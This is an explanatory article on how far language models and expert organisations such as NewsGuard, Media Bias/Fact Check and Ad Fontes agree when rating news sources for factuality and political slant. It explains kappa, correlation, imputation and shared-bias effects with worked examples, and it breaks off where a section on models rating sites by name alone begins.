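# How reliable language models are as raters of factuality and political slant

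## What the ratings measure and how agreement is counted

News ratings are judgements about how far readers can trust a piece of reporting, or the organisation behind it, and which political side it favours. Organisations such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check rate whole outlets, while fact-checking desks such as PolitiFact rate single statements by politicians. Each follows a rating scheme made up of criteria, a scale and a procedure. Researchers and companies now also ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to apply such schemes.

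Researchers use language models as raters mostly because they are fast and inexpensive and can handle a large volume of text. At PolitiFact, a writer researches each claim and recommends a verdict, and then a panel of at least three editors decides (Adair, *Principles of PolitiFact*, 2013). The staff cannot check everything that way, so they pick the claims that seem most newsworthy. For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 models during five weeks in March and April 2026, though these compared chatbot answers, not news articles. The models cost between 15 cents and 5 dollars per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input. At those prices, reading a 1,000-word news article would cost less than a cent.

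The quality of the ratings matters in two settings. First, developers of AI systems use language models to score other models' answers, for instance for factual errors or political lean, because no human team could read them all. A model that scores a source, a text, a claim or another model's output is called a model judge, and its errors affect the evaluation of every system it scores. Second, ratings can serve as public labels for readers. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) describes browser tools that show people a rating of the outlet they are reading, and automatic signals that could work like the nutrition label on food. In both settings, the usual test compares the model's rating with a reference rating, which is a human rating treated as the right answer.

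### Claims, publishers and slant

Factuality is whether a claim, or the set of claims in a text, is true or at least supported by the evidence. In a 2014 campaign debate John Kitzhaber, then governor of Oregon, called his state the most trade-dependent in the nation. Anyone with the trade figures can check that, and PolitiFact rated it False. Other claims are harder to rate. PolitiFact's scale has six steps, from True down to Pants on Fire, and Half True covers statements that are partly accurate but omit important details or lack context. Two fact-checkers who agree on all the facts can therefore choose different steps if they disagree about how much an omission matters.

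Source credibility is how far readers can rely on an outlet as a whole, based on its record and working practices. Srba and colleagues reviewed 175 papers and report that the field has no agreed definition of credibility or standard scale for it.

An outlet with low credibility can still publish accurate articles. Horne and Adalı (2018), in *An Exploration of Verbatim Content Republishing by News Producers*, searched more than 54,000 articles from 92 news producers for near word-for-word copies. They found Infowars, a site known for conspiracy theories, copying from the American broadcasters PBS and CNBC, and alternative news sites running complete stories from the Associated Press, the news agency, with proper credit. Someone rating the text of an accurate agency story on such a site should call it factual, while someone rating the publisher should still give a low mark. *Different Spirals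 of Sameness* (2019), a larger study of 713,000 articles from 194 sources, also found individual outlets that mix mainstream news with conspiracy stories. Horne and Adalı suspect that some outlets borrow sound reporting to look more credible. They also found that 58 percent of the copied articles had altered headlines, and that alternative outlets often changed the headline's emotional tone and bias, so a copied story can gain a slant even when its facts are unchanged.

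Slant is a lean towards one political side in wording, selection or emphasis, and it can occur even when every stated fact is true. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives an example from a conservative German newspaper's report on a poll about the public broadcaster ARD. The newspaper wrote that only half the respondents found ARD's programmes politically balanced, while 22 percent found them left-leaning. Both figures came from the poll, so a claim-by-claim fact-check would find no error, but the newspaper left out that 19 percent found ARD conservative.

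Slant through the choice of information seems to be more common than slant through wording. For *In Plain Sight* (2019), Fan, White and colleagues had annotators mark biased passages in 300 articles, which covered 100 events as reported by Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post. Of the 1,727 passages they marked, 72 percent were slanted by the choice of information and 28 percent by the wording. One Fox News article about Democratic presidential candidates who wanted to see the full Mueller report, on Russian interference in the 2016 election, added that several of them were using petitions on the subject to gather supporters' email addresses. Fan and colleagues note that the same detail would be harmless in an article about campaigning. Their annotators often settled such cases by checking whether the other two outlets had included the detail, which a rater with only one article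 cannot do. A single article is even less useful for detecting slant in the choice of stories. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) points out that research on that question needs an exhaustive record of what there was to report.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a rating comes out the same across raters or repetitions. Validity is whether the rating measures what its users want it to measure. Suppose two raters sort 100 news sites and agree on every one because both call a site trustworthy whenever its design looks professional. Their ratings are perfectly reliable but have little validity, since they are wrong about every professional-looking site that publishes fabrications. *Reliability and measurement error*, a course chapter on medical tests from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that agreement does not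 guarantee accuracy, but also that an unreliable test cannot be very accurate.

A language model can repeat its own verdicts almost perfectly even when they are biased, so it is easy to mistake consistency for accuracy. Norman and colleagues had 21 language-model judges choose the better of two chatbot answers, and showed each pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, both from 2025, scored above 0.95 for agreement with their own earlier verdicts, but they also had the strongest tendency to favor answers in a particular position. Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one position about 69 percent of the time, while a judge that considered only the answers would have chosen it 50 percent of the time.

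*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges change their verdicts when they should, which consistency checks don't measure. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Human annotators had separated edits that altered only the style, which should have left the verdict unchanged, from edits that altered the claim itself, which should have changed it. One edit of the second kind turned "may improve performance in this basin" into a statement about all basins. Across seven judges, at a setting where verdicts stayed the same on 94.5 percent of the stylistic edits, they changed on only 31.9 percent of the edits that altered the claim. It is not known whether the proportions would be similar for news, but the same design can test whether a judge measures slant, by adding slant to a text and checking whether the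 rating changes.

People mean different things by "slant," which complicates ratings even before agreement is counted. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, had 354 people in the United States and four language models rate a pool of 300 articles on a scale from 1 to 6, under different definitions of the same kind of bias. People's average rating for "linguistic bias" was 3.77 when the definition referred to biased word choice and 2.97 when it referred to demeaning labels. For political bias, changing the definition moved the human average by at most 0.19 points. It moved the models' averages more, by 0.40 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, and 0.76 for the older GPT-4o. Two teams can therefore publish bias ratings that are each reliable but measure different things. We learn little from comparing a model with human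 raters unless both used the same definition.

Nobody can look up a site's true credibility or an article's true slant, so most studies treat agreement with experts as evidence that a model's ratings are valid. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the experts' judgment is, and the experts' disagreements with each other limit how closely any model can match them.

### Percent agreement and kappa

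The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same rating:

$$p_o = \frac{\text{items rated the same}}{\text{all items}}$$

Its weakness shows when one answer is much more common than the other. Raters who both say "reliable" nearly every time will agree nearly every time, whatever they know about the sites. The statistician Jacob Cohen, as McHugh recounts, reasoned that raters who merely guess will agree on some items, and that a measure of reliability should allow for it. His kappa does so by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

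$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa divides the raters' agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

Take two raters who each sort 100 news sites. Each calls 90 of them reliable, and they agree on 86. Those totals fix the whole table:

| | Rater 2: reliable | Rater 2: unreliable | Total |
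|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: reliable | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| Rater 1: unreliable | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

UCSF suggests picturing chance agreement with jars of jellybeans. Each rater has a jar of 90 green beans and 10 red ones and, for every site, draws a bean without looking, with green meaning reliable and red meaning unreliable. Both draw green with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both draw red with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they would agree by chance on 82 percent of sites. With the observed agreement of 86 percent, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. The raters agreed on only three of the 17 sites that at least one of them called unreliable. If each rater had called 50 sites reliable instead of 90, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 86 percent would have given a kappa of 0.72.

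Some statisticians find this harsh, because nobody told the raters in advance that nine sites in ten were fine. If both raters worked that out for themselves, perhaps they deserve some credit for it, but kappa doesn't include any. When most items fall into one category, kappa can be close to zero even though the raters almost always agree. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight people applied a checklist to 20 medical records, and one item had 97 percent agreement but a Fleiss' kappa (the version for more than two raters) of 0.027. News sites often fall mostly into one category too, so a kappa is hard to interpret without the percent agreement and the share of items in each category.

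Percent agreement and kappa also have to cover the same items to be comparable. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human verdict 85 percent of the time on MT-Bench, a standard collection of chatbot answers that people have compared in pairs, but with a kappa of only 0.51. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason for the gap, can explain only part of it. If both numbers described the same pairs, chance agreement would have to be about 0.69, but verdicts split evenly between two answers would give 0.50. The 85 percent excludes pairs that human judges called a tie, which probably explains much of the rest of the gap.

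On a scale with several ordered steps, such as PolitiFact's, plain kappa counts a small disagreement the same as a large one. Weighted kappa counts small disagreements as partial agreement, and the researcher chooses how much. In a worked example from UCSF, one set of medical ratings on a five-step scale has a kappa of 0.54 without weights, 0.72 with one common set of weights and 0.86 with another. Krippendorff's alpha, used in many studies of news ratings, is a related measure that works with any number of raters and with ordered scales.

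### Agreeing on order and agreeing on a cut-off

When raters give scores, say from 0 to 100, researchers usually report a correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. With $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the two raters' scores of site $i$, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for their averages, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

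It runs from −1 to 1, and it comes out high when the sites that one rater scores above their own average are also the ones the other rater scores above theirs. Rank correlation, or Spearman's rho, drops the scores and keeps only the order. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of site $i$, and there are $n$ sites and no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Two raters who order five sites identically get a rho of 1. If one of them swaps the top two, the squared rank differences add up to 2 and rho falls to 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

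Neither correlation registers how strict a rater is. In the table below both raters score five sites, and anything under 60 counts as unreliable.

| Site | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 1's verdict | Rater 2's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 75 | reliable | reliable |
| B | 85 | 65 | reliable | reliable |
| C | 75 | 55 | reliable | unreliable |
| D | 65 | 45 | reliable | unreliable |
| E | 40 | 20 | unreliable | unreliable |

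Both raters rank the sites in the same order, and Rater 2's scores are always exactly 20 points lower than Rater 1's, so rho and Pearson's r are both 1. But the raters classify two of the five sites, C and D, differently, so percent agreement is only 60 percent, and kappa is 0.29. For this reason, UCSF calls correlation coefficients useless for detecting systematic bias between raters.

Real studies show a gap in the same direction. In *The Testing Effect and Far Transfer*, a psychology experiment, raters who marked test answers as right or wrong reached kappas of 0.74 and 0.82, while the total scores they gave correlated at 0.93 and 0.97. Part of the difference arises because errors on single answers can cancel out when the answers are added up. Still, agreement between the same raters on the same task can be reported as about 0.95 or about 0.75, depending on the statistic. Studies of model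 judges also vary in which statistic they report. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) compared 13 studies that gave percent agreement and 10 that gave kappa, and it lists Pearson's, Spearman's and several other coefficients as common alternatives.

The right measure of agreement depends on what the ratings are for. A search engine that ranks better sources higher needs the order to be right, and rank correlation is a fair test of that. A label that marks a site as unreliable depends on the cut-off, and a model can have an excellent rank correlation with experts while labeling twice as many sites as they do. If two raters differ only in strictness, adjusting a cut-off can fix the disagreement. In the table, lowering Rater 2's cut-off from 60 to 40 makes the two raters agree on all five sites. This would not work for the raters of the 100 sites, who are equally strict: each flagged ten sites,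 but not the same ten.

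## How far expert ratings of news sites agree

Experts who rate news sites mostly agree on how the sites rank in quality. They agree less about how many sites are unreliable, and they can differ widely over partisan sites in the middle of the range. They disagree partly because rating organizations use different criteria and combine them in different ways.

### How three organizations reach a rating

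NewsGuard, an American company that employs journalists as analysts, covers more than 35,000 news sources, according to NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings*. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, in the version of April 2026, sets out nine criteria with fixed points that add up to 100. Five of them concern credibility and carry 75 points:

- not publishing false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level (22)
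- gathering and presenting information responsibly (18)
- correcting errors (12.5)
- handling the difference between news and opinion responsibly (12.5)
- avoiding deceptive headlines (10)

The remaining 25 points are for transparency: disclosing ownership and financing (7.5), labeling advertising (7.5), saying who is in charge (5) and naming authors (5). An analyst checks the site, drafts a report and asks the publisher for comment on any criterion the site may fail. At least one senior editor and the company's co-CEOs then review the report.

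NewsGuard considers a site unreliable if it scores below 60. The company used to mark such sites with a red icon and all others with a green one. It now displays the score itself because the two colors hid the difference between a site with 65 points and one with 95 (NewsGuard's *Note to Users*). Many researchers still divide sites at 60.

Every criterion is pass-fail and worth at least 5 points, so passing or failing a single one can change a site's score noticeably. Fox News had 57 points in ratings from 2022, and passing any one more criterion would have put it above the 60-point threshold. A site could also fail the two heaviest criteria, on false content and responsible reporting, and still reach exactly 60 by passing the other seven, though a site that publishes many falsehoods would probably fail the criterion on corrections too.

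Media Bias/Fact Check is an independent website that has reviewed 10,808 sources, by the count in Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data*. Its reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories from each source. Under the rules in force since January 2025, which Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* describes, they give marks from 0 (best) to 10 for failed fact-checks, sourcing, transparency and one-sidedness, with weights of 40, 25, 25 and 10 percent. A source with marks of 4, 6, 7 and 6 gets

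$$0.40 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 6 + 0.25 \times 7 + 0.10 \times 6 = 5.45$$

which counts as "Mixed" factual reporting. Researchers, contractors and volunteers may contribute evidence, but one primary editor has the final say on every rating.

Media Bias/Fact Check scores political bias separately and also counts it toward an overall credibility rating. A small, recently founded site with a "High" mark for factual reporting gets 6 points and "High" credibility if the reviewers place it in the political center, but 4 points and "Medium" credibility if they place it on the left or right. Heavy traffic and ten years of existence can add up to three more points.

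Ad Fontes Media, the company behind a widely shared chart of media bias, starts with individual articles. Each article is read and scored separately by three analysts, who identify as left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning. The analysts then compare scores, discuss discrepancies and adjust their scores where needed, and the company averages the results. It has rated more than 94,600 articles and shows from over 4,770 sources, according to its *Methodology*. The public chart uses only human ratings, but business customers can also get ratings made by humans and AI together.

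The company's reliability scale runs from 0 to 64. Fact reporting scores 48 or more, analysis 32 to 48 and opinion 24 to 32, according to the company's founder (Otero (2021), in *White Paper*), so even an accurate, well-argued opinion piece gets at most half the points. Articles below 24 count much more heavily toward a site's average than others do, because Otero considers a source highly unreliable if even 5 percent of its content is inaccurate or fabricated. A site that publishes only accurate, clearly labeled opinion could therefore get full marks from NewsGuard and at most half marks from Ad Fontes.

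### Six sets of ratings compared

The largest comparison of such ratings is by Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*. They collected six sets, which together covered 11,520 web domains:

| Rating set | Domains rated |
|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 8,178 |
| Lasser and colleagues' compilation of existing lists | 4,767 |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | 3,216 |
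| Iffy index of unreliable sources | 1,388 |
| Ad Fontes Media | 283 |
| Eight professional fact-checkers | 60 |

The sets of ratings overlap little. NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check both rated 1,691 domains, which is 17 percent of the domains rated by either. NewsGuard shared 264 domains with Ad Fontes and 44 with the fact-checkers. Lin and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and correlated each pair of sets over their shared domains. Pearson correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.86 and rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.90.

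The upper end of that range fits the "high level of correspondence" in the title, but the lower end does not. At a Pearson correlation of 0.86, one set of scores accounts for 74 percent of the variation in the other, while at 0.32 it accounts for only 10 percent.

Some of these pairs were also bound to agree because the six sets are not independent. The Iffy index consists of domains that Media Bias/Fact Check rated low in credibility. Lasser's compilation appears to be the list described in *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts in communications* (2022), which includes ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and several other organizations. Three of the fifteen pairs therefore share a source.

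The Iffy index may have lowered other correlations. It lists only bad sites, so Lin and colleagues gave a 0 to every domain on it and a 1 to all the rest. WhatDoesItMean got a 1 because it was not on the list, even though the fact-checkers had given it the lowest possible score.

### The same order, different cut-offs

Lin and colleagues also counted how many domains each set of ratings places below 0.60, the equivalent of NewsGuard's cut-off. The fact-checkers scored 80 percent of their domains below it, while Ad Fontes scored 29 percent of its domains below it. A researcher measuring the spread of misinformation would get very different answers depending on which set they used.

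Most of this gap could come from the choice of sites. The fact-checkers' 60 domains included 18 fake-news sites and 22 hyperpartisan ones, while Ad Fontes's freely available ratings cover mostly good sites. But the two also differ on the same sites. Among the examples that Lin and colleagues printed, ten have scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, Ad Fontes and the fact-checkers:

| Site | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers |
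|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Washington Post | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| USA Today | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Raw Story | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Newsmax | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Before It's News | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The fact-checkers put seven of these ten below 0.60, and Ad Fontes put four below it. The widest split is over Common Dreams, a progressive news site, which gets 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from the fact-checkers. The fact-checkers rated how much they trusted each site, a simpler question than the other raters answered. Nearly all the raters agree about the extremes. The news agency Reuters gets 1.00 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.96 from Ad Fontes, and Natural News, a site known for health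 misinformation, gets 0.11 and 0.03 from the same two raters.

Ratings can correlate strongly overall because raters agree about the extremes, even when they disagree about how to rank similar sites. Over all ten sites in the table, the rank correlation between Ad Fontes and the fact-checkers is 0.78, mostly because both place newspapers above partisan sites and partisan sites above Before It's News, which publishes conspiracy theories. Over the five sites from Fox News to Newsmax, the correlation is 0.10, and the two rank the four newspapers in exactly opposite orders. The ten sites were hand-picked, so they cannot show how large this effect is in the full data.

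The same point can be put in a formula. Suppose that each rater's score is a site's true quality plus a random error, and that both raters make errors of the same size. With $\sigma_q$ for the spread (standard deviation) of true quality in the sample and $\sigma_e$ for the spread of the errors, the expected correlation between the raters is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

If raters' errors are 15 points and the quality of the sites varies by 30 points, the correlation is 900/(900 + 225) = 0.80. If the same raters, with the same errors, score sites whose quality varies by only 10 points, the correlation drops to 100/(100 + 225) = 0.31. The range from 0.32 to 0.86 therefore does not by itself show that some pairs of experts agree better than others, because each pair is compared on a different group of sites.

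Samples of news sites often span a wide range of ratings. In *Misinformation and Polarization around COVID-19 vaccines in France, Germany, and Italy* (2024), the NewsGuard scores of sites shared on Twitter cluster at the two ends, with many at 60 or more and many at 30 or less. The study counts only sites at 30 or below as low in credibility. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) uses the same cut-off and counts sites above 60 as mainstream. Fox News, with 57 points, and Breitbart, with 50, therefore belong to neither group, although the usual cut-off of 60 would make both unreliable. Leaving out sites with middling scores makes the labels less likely to be wrong, but it also removes the sites on which raters are most likely to differ.

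Expert ratings can still agree closely when a cut-off is used to separate reliable from unreliable sites. Lasser's team compared the "unreliable" labels in a list they compiled with NewsGuard scores below 60. For the 1,677 domains in both sources, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84. The list draws on several catalogs of fake-news sites, so many of these domains were probably easy to classify.

### Combining the ratings into one score

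To cover as many sites as possible despite the small overlaps between sets of ratings, Lin and colleagues used imputation, estimating each missing score from the existing ones. Their program uses sites with several ratings to work out how each rating usually relates to the others, then predicts the missing scores from that. It repeats this with the improved estimates, one rater's scores at a time, and leaves the real ratings unchanged.

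Most of the resulting table is estimated. Excluding Iffy, which gives every domain a value, five raters and 11,520 domains make 57,600 possible scores, and about 16,500 of these (29 percent) existed. The program estimated more than 99 percent of the fact-checkers' scores. Lin and colleagues produced several completed tables with different settings and kept the one in which the raters' scores correlated most strongly on average. This choice is reasonable if a single underlying quality exists, but it makes correlations in the completed table poor evidence of agreement. The range from 0.32 to 0.86 comes from the original scores, so it does not have this problem. In simulations, the method recovered deliberately hidden scores "relatively well."

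The second step was principal component analysis, which condenses many columns of scores into a few. The first principal component is the weighted sum

$$PC_1 = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_k x_k$$

where $x_1$ to $x_k$ are a site's scores in the $k$ columns. The analysis chooses the weights, whose squares must add up to 1, so that the sum varies as much as possible from site to site. If all raters measure roughly the same thing, this one number captures most of the differences between sites. In Lin and colleagues' data it captured 68 percent of the variance. For comparison, 16 columns of equal variance that all correlated with one another at 0.66 would give the same figure.

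The analysis used 16 columns because three of the six sets rate sites on more than one dimension. For Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes, Lin and colleagues included a column for accuracy or reliability, a column for lack of political bias, and two more for the mean and the minimum of these. A mean tends to correlate with the numbers it is calculated from, so some of the 68 percent comes from how the columns were constructed. The combined score also reflects political bias as well as factuality, so a site can lose points for being partisan.

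The published score excludes NewsGuard's ratings because the company does not allow others to publish aggregates that include them. Lin and colleagues report very similar results with NewsGuard included. Because of the exclusion, later studies can compare a model with both NewsGuard and the combined score without counting NewsGuard twice.

On the combined scale, Reuters has 1.00, the New York Times 0.86, MSNBC 0.59, the Daily Caller 0.47, the Gateway Pundit 0.11 and Natural News 0.00. Scores in the middle are harder to interpret. Common Dreams and Fox News have nearly the same combined score, 0.54 and 0.53, but raters disagree much more about Common Dreams. Leaving out the all-or-nothing Iffy column, scores for Fox News range from 0.48 to 0.61, and those for Common Dreams from 0.03 to 0.75. The combined score is therefore close to what most raters gave Fox News, but few raters scored Common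 Dreams near 0.54. A model that rates Common Dreams at 0.75 would match Media Bias/Fact Check exactly and still be far from the combined score.

Science Feedback, a nonprofit that checks scientific claims, has a later and larger collection with a similar weakness. Its *Consensus Credibility Scores* cover 24,118 domains and average the scores of all available raters. They treat Lin's combined score, Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes as three separate raters, although Lin's score already includes the other two. Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes are therefore counted more than once, which can make the consensus about a site seem broader than it is.

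### Where the raters part ways

*A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability* (Pratelli and Petrocchi, 2022) compared NewsGuard's ratings of 31 Italian news outlets with those of the Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit that scores outlets by their risk of carrying disinformation. It compared individual criteria because overall scores do not show which judgments cause a disagreement. With a cut-off of 60 for NewsGuard and 50 for the Index, the two gave the same verdict on 24 outlets (77 percent), approving of 20 and rejecting four. NewsGuard approved of the other seven, which the Index rejected.

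Kappa for these verdicts is only 0.42. NewsGuard approved of 27 outlets and the Index of 20, so they would have agreed on about 61 percent by chance. The alpha for Lasser's list was much higher, at 0.84, and differences between the samples probably explain much of the gap. The Italian outlets represented the country's established news market and included far fewer blatant fakes. In all seven disagreements, NewsGuard approved of the outlet and the Index did not, as would happen if the Index were simply stricter. A lower cut-off for the Index might then remove some of the disagreements, but readers can't check this because Pratelli and Petrocchi's contract with the Index kept them from publishing its scores.

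To compare the criteria, they matched each one with its nearest equivalents in the other scheme and counted the outlets that received the same evaluation under both:

| NewsGuard criterion | Outlets with matching evaluations |
|---|---|
| Separates news from opinion | 100% |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 97% |
| Presents information responsibly | 94% |
| Names authors | 84% |
| Does not repeatedly publish false content | 71% |
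| Corrects errors | 52% |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 32% |
| Labels advertising | 23% |
| Says who is in charge | 16% |

The raters agreed about headlines and tone, which seem like matters of judgment, but not about ownership, which anyone can look up. The transparency criteria have similar names but measure different things. NewsGuard asks whether a site discloses its owners and funding, while the Index counts a site's sources of revenue and how many separate executives and editors it lists. An outlet that openly states that it has one funder would satisfy NewsGuard but score poorly on the Index. Some of the high agreement on content may also be due to chance, if nearly every outlet passed those criteria.

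The two organizations also worked at different times, from different articles and with different staff. Pratelli and Petrocchi, who helped produce the Index's ratings, are computer scientists, while NewsGuard's analysts are journalists. Pratelli and Petrocchi cite earlier research in which journalists and scientists with experience of such work also did not fully agree on the credibility of news.

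Two earlier studies found less agreement than Lin and colleagues did. *Higher Ground?* (Bozarth, Saraf and Budak, 2020) examined whether the choice of list changes what researchers conclude about fake news in the 2016 American election. It combined five lists of fake-news sites with three lists of traditional ones. The amount of fake news varied significantly between combinations, but changes over time were more stable. Lin and colleagues object that this work treated the overlap between lists as agreement, when a site may be missing from a list because nobody reviewed it rather than because an expert judged it reliable. Still, anyone who uses a list to count fake news has to treat missing sites as harmless, so differences between lists affect the count.

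Mensio and Alani (2019), in *News Source Credibility in the Eyes of Different Assessors*, compared raters that included NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and Web of Trust, a service that collects ratings from ordinary users. On average, only 28 percent of the sites in one rater's collection also appeared in another's. Some pairs of raters agreed much more than others. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to the inclusion of non-experts, which is plausible, but the two studies also used different statistics, so their figures are not comparable. Mensio and Alani measured agreement by cosine similarity, which compares two lists of scores without first subtracting each rater's average. If one rater gives three sites 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 and another gives them 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, their cosine similarity is 0.98 and their Pearson correlation is −1.

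Even converting ratings to a common scale involves choices. Mensio and Alani placed Media Bias/Fact Check's "Mixed" at the middle of their scale and "High" at the top, while Science Feedback converts the same labels to 0.4 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If another rater gives a "Mixed" site 0.45 out of 1, it is stricter than Media Bias/Fact Check under the first conversion but more lenient under the second.

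### Agreement on slant

Ratings of political slant are also hard to compare because the schemes measure different things. Media Bias/Fact Check bases 70 percent of its bias score on the positions a source promotes, split equally between economics (from communism to unregulated capitalism) and social values. The balance of the source's news reports and the slant of its editorials count for 15 percent each. Ad Fontes compares an article's positions with those of current American politicians and also considers the article's language and what it leaves out. Its scale runs from −42 on the left to +42 on the right. The position of the Democratic Party's leaders marks the line between "skews left" and "hyper-partisan left", so the rating of an unchanged article can change if the party's positions shift.

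Another method is to rate outlets by their audience instead of their content. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, asked liberals and conservatives which news sources they trusted. *NELA-GT-2018* (2019), a collection of news articles with ratings of their sources, includes Pew's results as a label for how well an outlet's bias matches its readers, separate from any judgment of its accuracy. An audience score can make an outlet look more or less slanted than it is. Conservatives may distrust an outlet for reporting accurately on a politician they like, and a slanted outlet may have readers on both sides because of its sports pages.

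Opinion sections often cause ratings to differ. Otero writes that the New York Times leans left and the Wall Street Journal leans right on Ad Fontes's chart largely because of their opinion pieces, since strongly biased articles count for more in the average. Someone who rated only the news pages could place both papers closer to the center without being wrong.

Lin and colleagues report that the additional dimensions in their data, including the bias ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes, correlated "relatively strongly" with one another. This is only limited evidence that the schemes agree, because Lin and colleagues had converted bias into unbiasedness, which is highest at the political center and falls towards either side. A far-left and a far-right site get the same low value, so the correlation cannot show whether two organizations place a site on the same side.

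Averaging raises the same problem for slant as for credibility. AllSides, another American rating organization, sorts outlets into five categories from left to right. *Different Spirals of Sameness* converted AllSides' labels and those of two other schemes to numbers between −1 and 1 and added them up. An outlet rated left in one scheme and right in another ends up near zero, just like an outlet rated neutral in all three.

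People who rate individual articles using the same definition can agree fairly well. For *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models*, Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2025) had two media specialists and a doctoral student judge Italian news articles with the authors' and publishers' names removed. Two of the three rated each article for bias on a four-step scale from "biased" to "unbiased." They chose the same step for 261 of 340 articles, or 77 percent, and were two or more steps apart on only four. They disagreed more often about the headline's accuracy, on 108 articles.

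These figures probably make the annotators look somewhat more consistent than they were. They could consult each other when in doubt, and if they considered most of the articles fairly neutral, they would often have agreed by chance. The scale also runs only from biased to unbiased, so they never had to say which side an article favored.

### Whether agreeing experts could share a bias

Lin and colleagues take the agreement between raters as a sign that the differences between sites "may be veridical," meaning that the sites really do differ in quality. But raters with the same outlook would also agree. Their scores would correlate if most of them distrusted conservative outlets, small outlets, or outlets outside professional journalism.

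Adding a shared bias to the earlier formula shows why a correlation cannot settle the matter. Let each score be the site's true quality, plus a bias common to all raters, plus the rater's own error. If these three are unrelated to one another and $\sigma_b$ is the spread of the common bias, the expected correlation becomes

$$r = \frac{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

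A bias that raters share raises the correlation between their ratings just as true quality does. Averaging many raters' scores reduces their individual errors but not the shared bias. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that biases unique to one set of ratings have less influence on their combined score, but that biases present in all the sets carry over into it.

The expert raters may share some biases. Media Bias/Fact Check relies on the verdicts of fact-checkers who belong to the International Fact-Checking Network, and the eight fact-checkers in Lin's data came from the same network. NewsGuard's analysts are trained journalists who judge sites by the customs of their profession, such as bylines and published corrections. NewsGuard itself says this goes wrong when outlets in dangerous places withhold their reporters' names for safety, because otherwise excellent ones then get 95 points instead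 of 100.

A shared political bias is a less convincing explanation for the agreement at the extremes, because raters don't need a common ideology to prefer Reuters to a site that invents medical claims. Politics is more likely to affect ratings of the partisan sites in the middle, where raters agree least. The fact-checkers in the table also did not simply favor the left, since they gave Common Dreams and Raw Story lower scores than Breitbart and Newsmax. But four sites are a weak test, and a bias could lower the scores of all partisan sites without changing their order.

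Raters with different politics would provide better evidence if they scored the same articles before talking to each other. Ad Fontes collects such scores every day. Its left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts each rate an article alone before comparing scores. Otero writes that their placements are "generally quite close" regardless of the analyst's politics, but gives no figure. The published ratings average the scores analysts give after discussion, when they may already have persuaded one another. Close agreement in the first scores would still rule out only partisan bias. All the analysts live in the United States and learn the same method, which one person devised, so they could still make the same mistakes.

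## Language models rating thousands of news sites by name

Analysts at NewsGuard and Ad Fontes read a site before they score it, but researchers who test language models as raters often give the model only the site's name. The model then has to rely on what it learned about the site in training. Such ratings can cover thousands of sites, but a model may have learned little about a small site or may confuse it with another.

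The main study of name-only rating is *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* by Yang and Menczer (2023, revised 2025). They tested nine models from 2024, now several generations old. Four came from OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and o1-mini), two from Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro) and three from Meta (Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters). The Gemini Pro version is uncertain because the paper names 1.5 but gives the technical identifier for 1.0.

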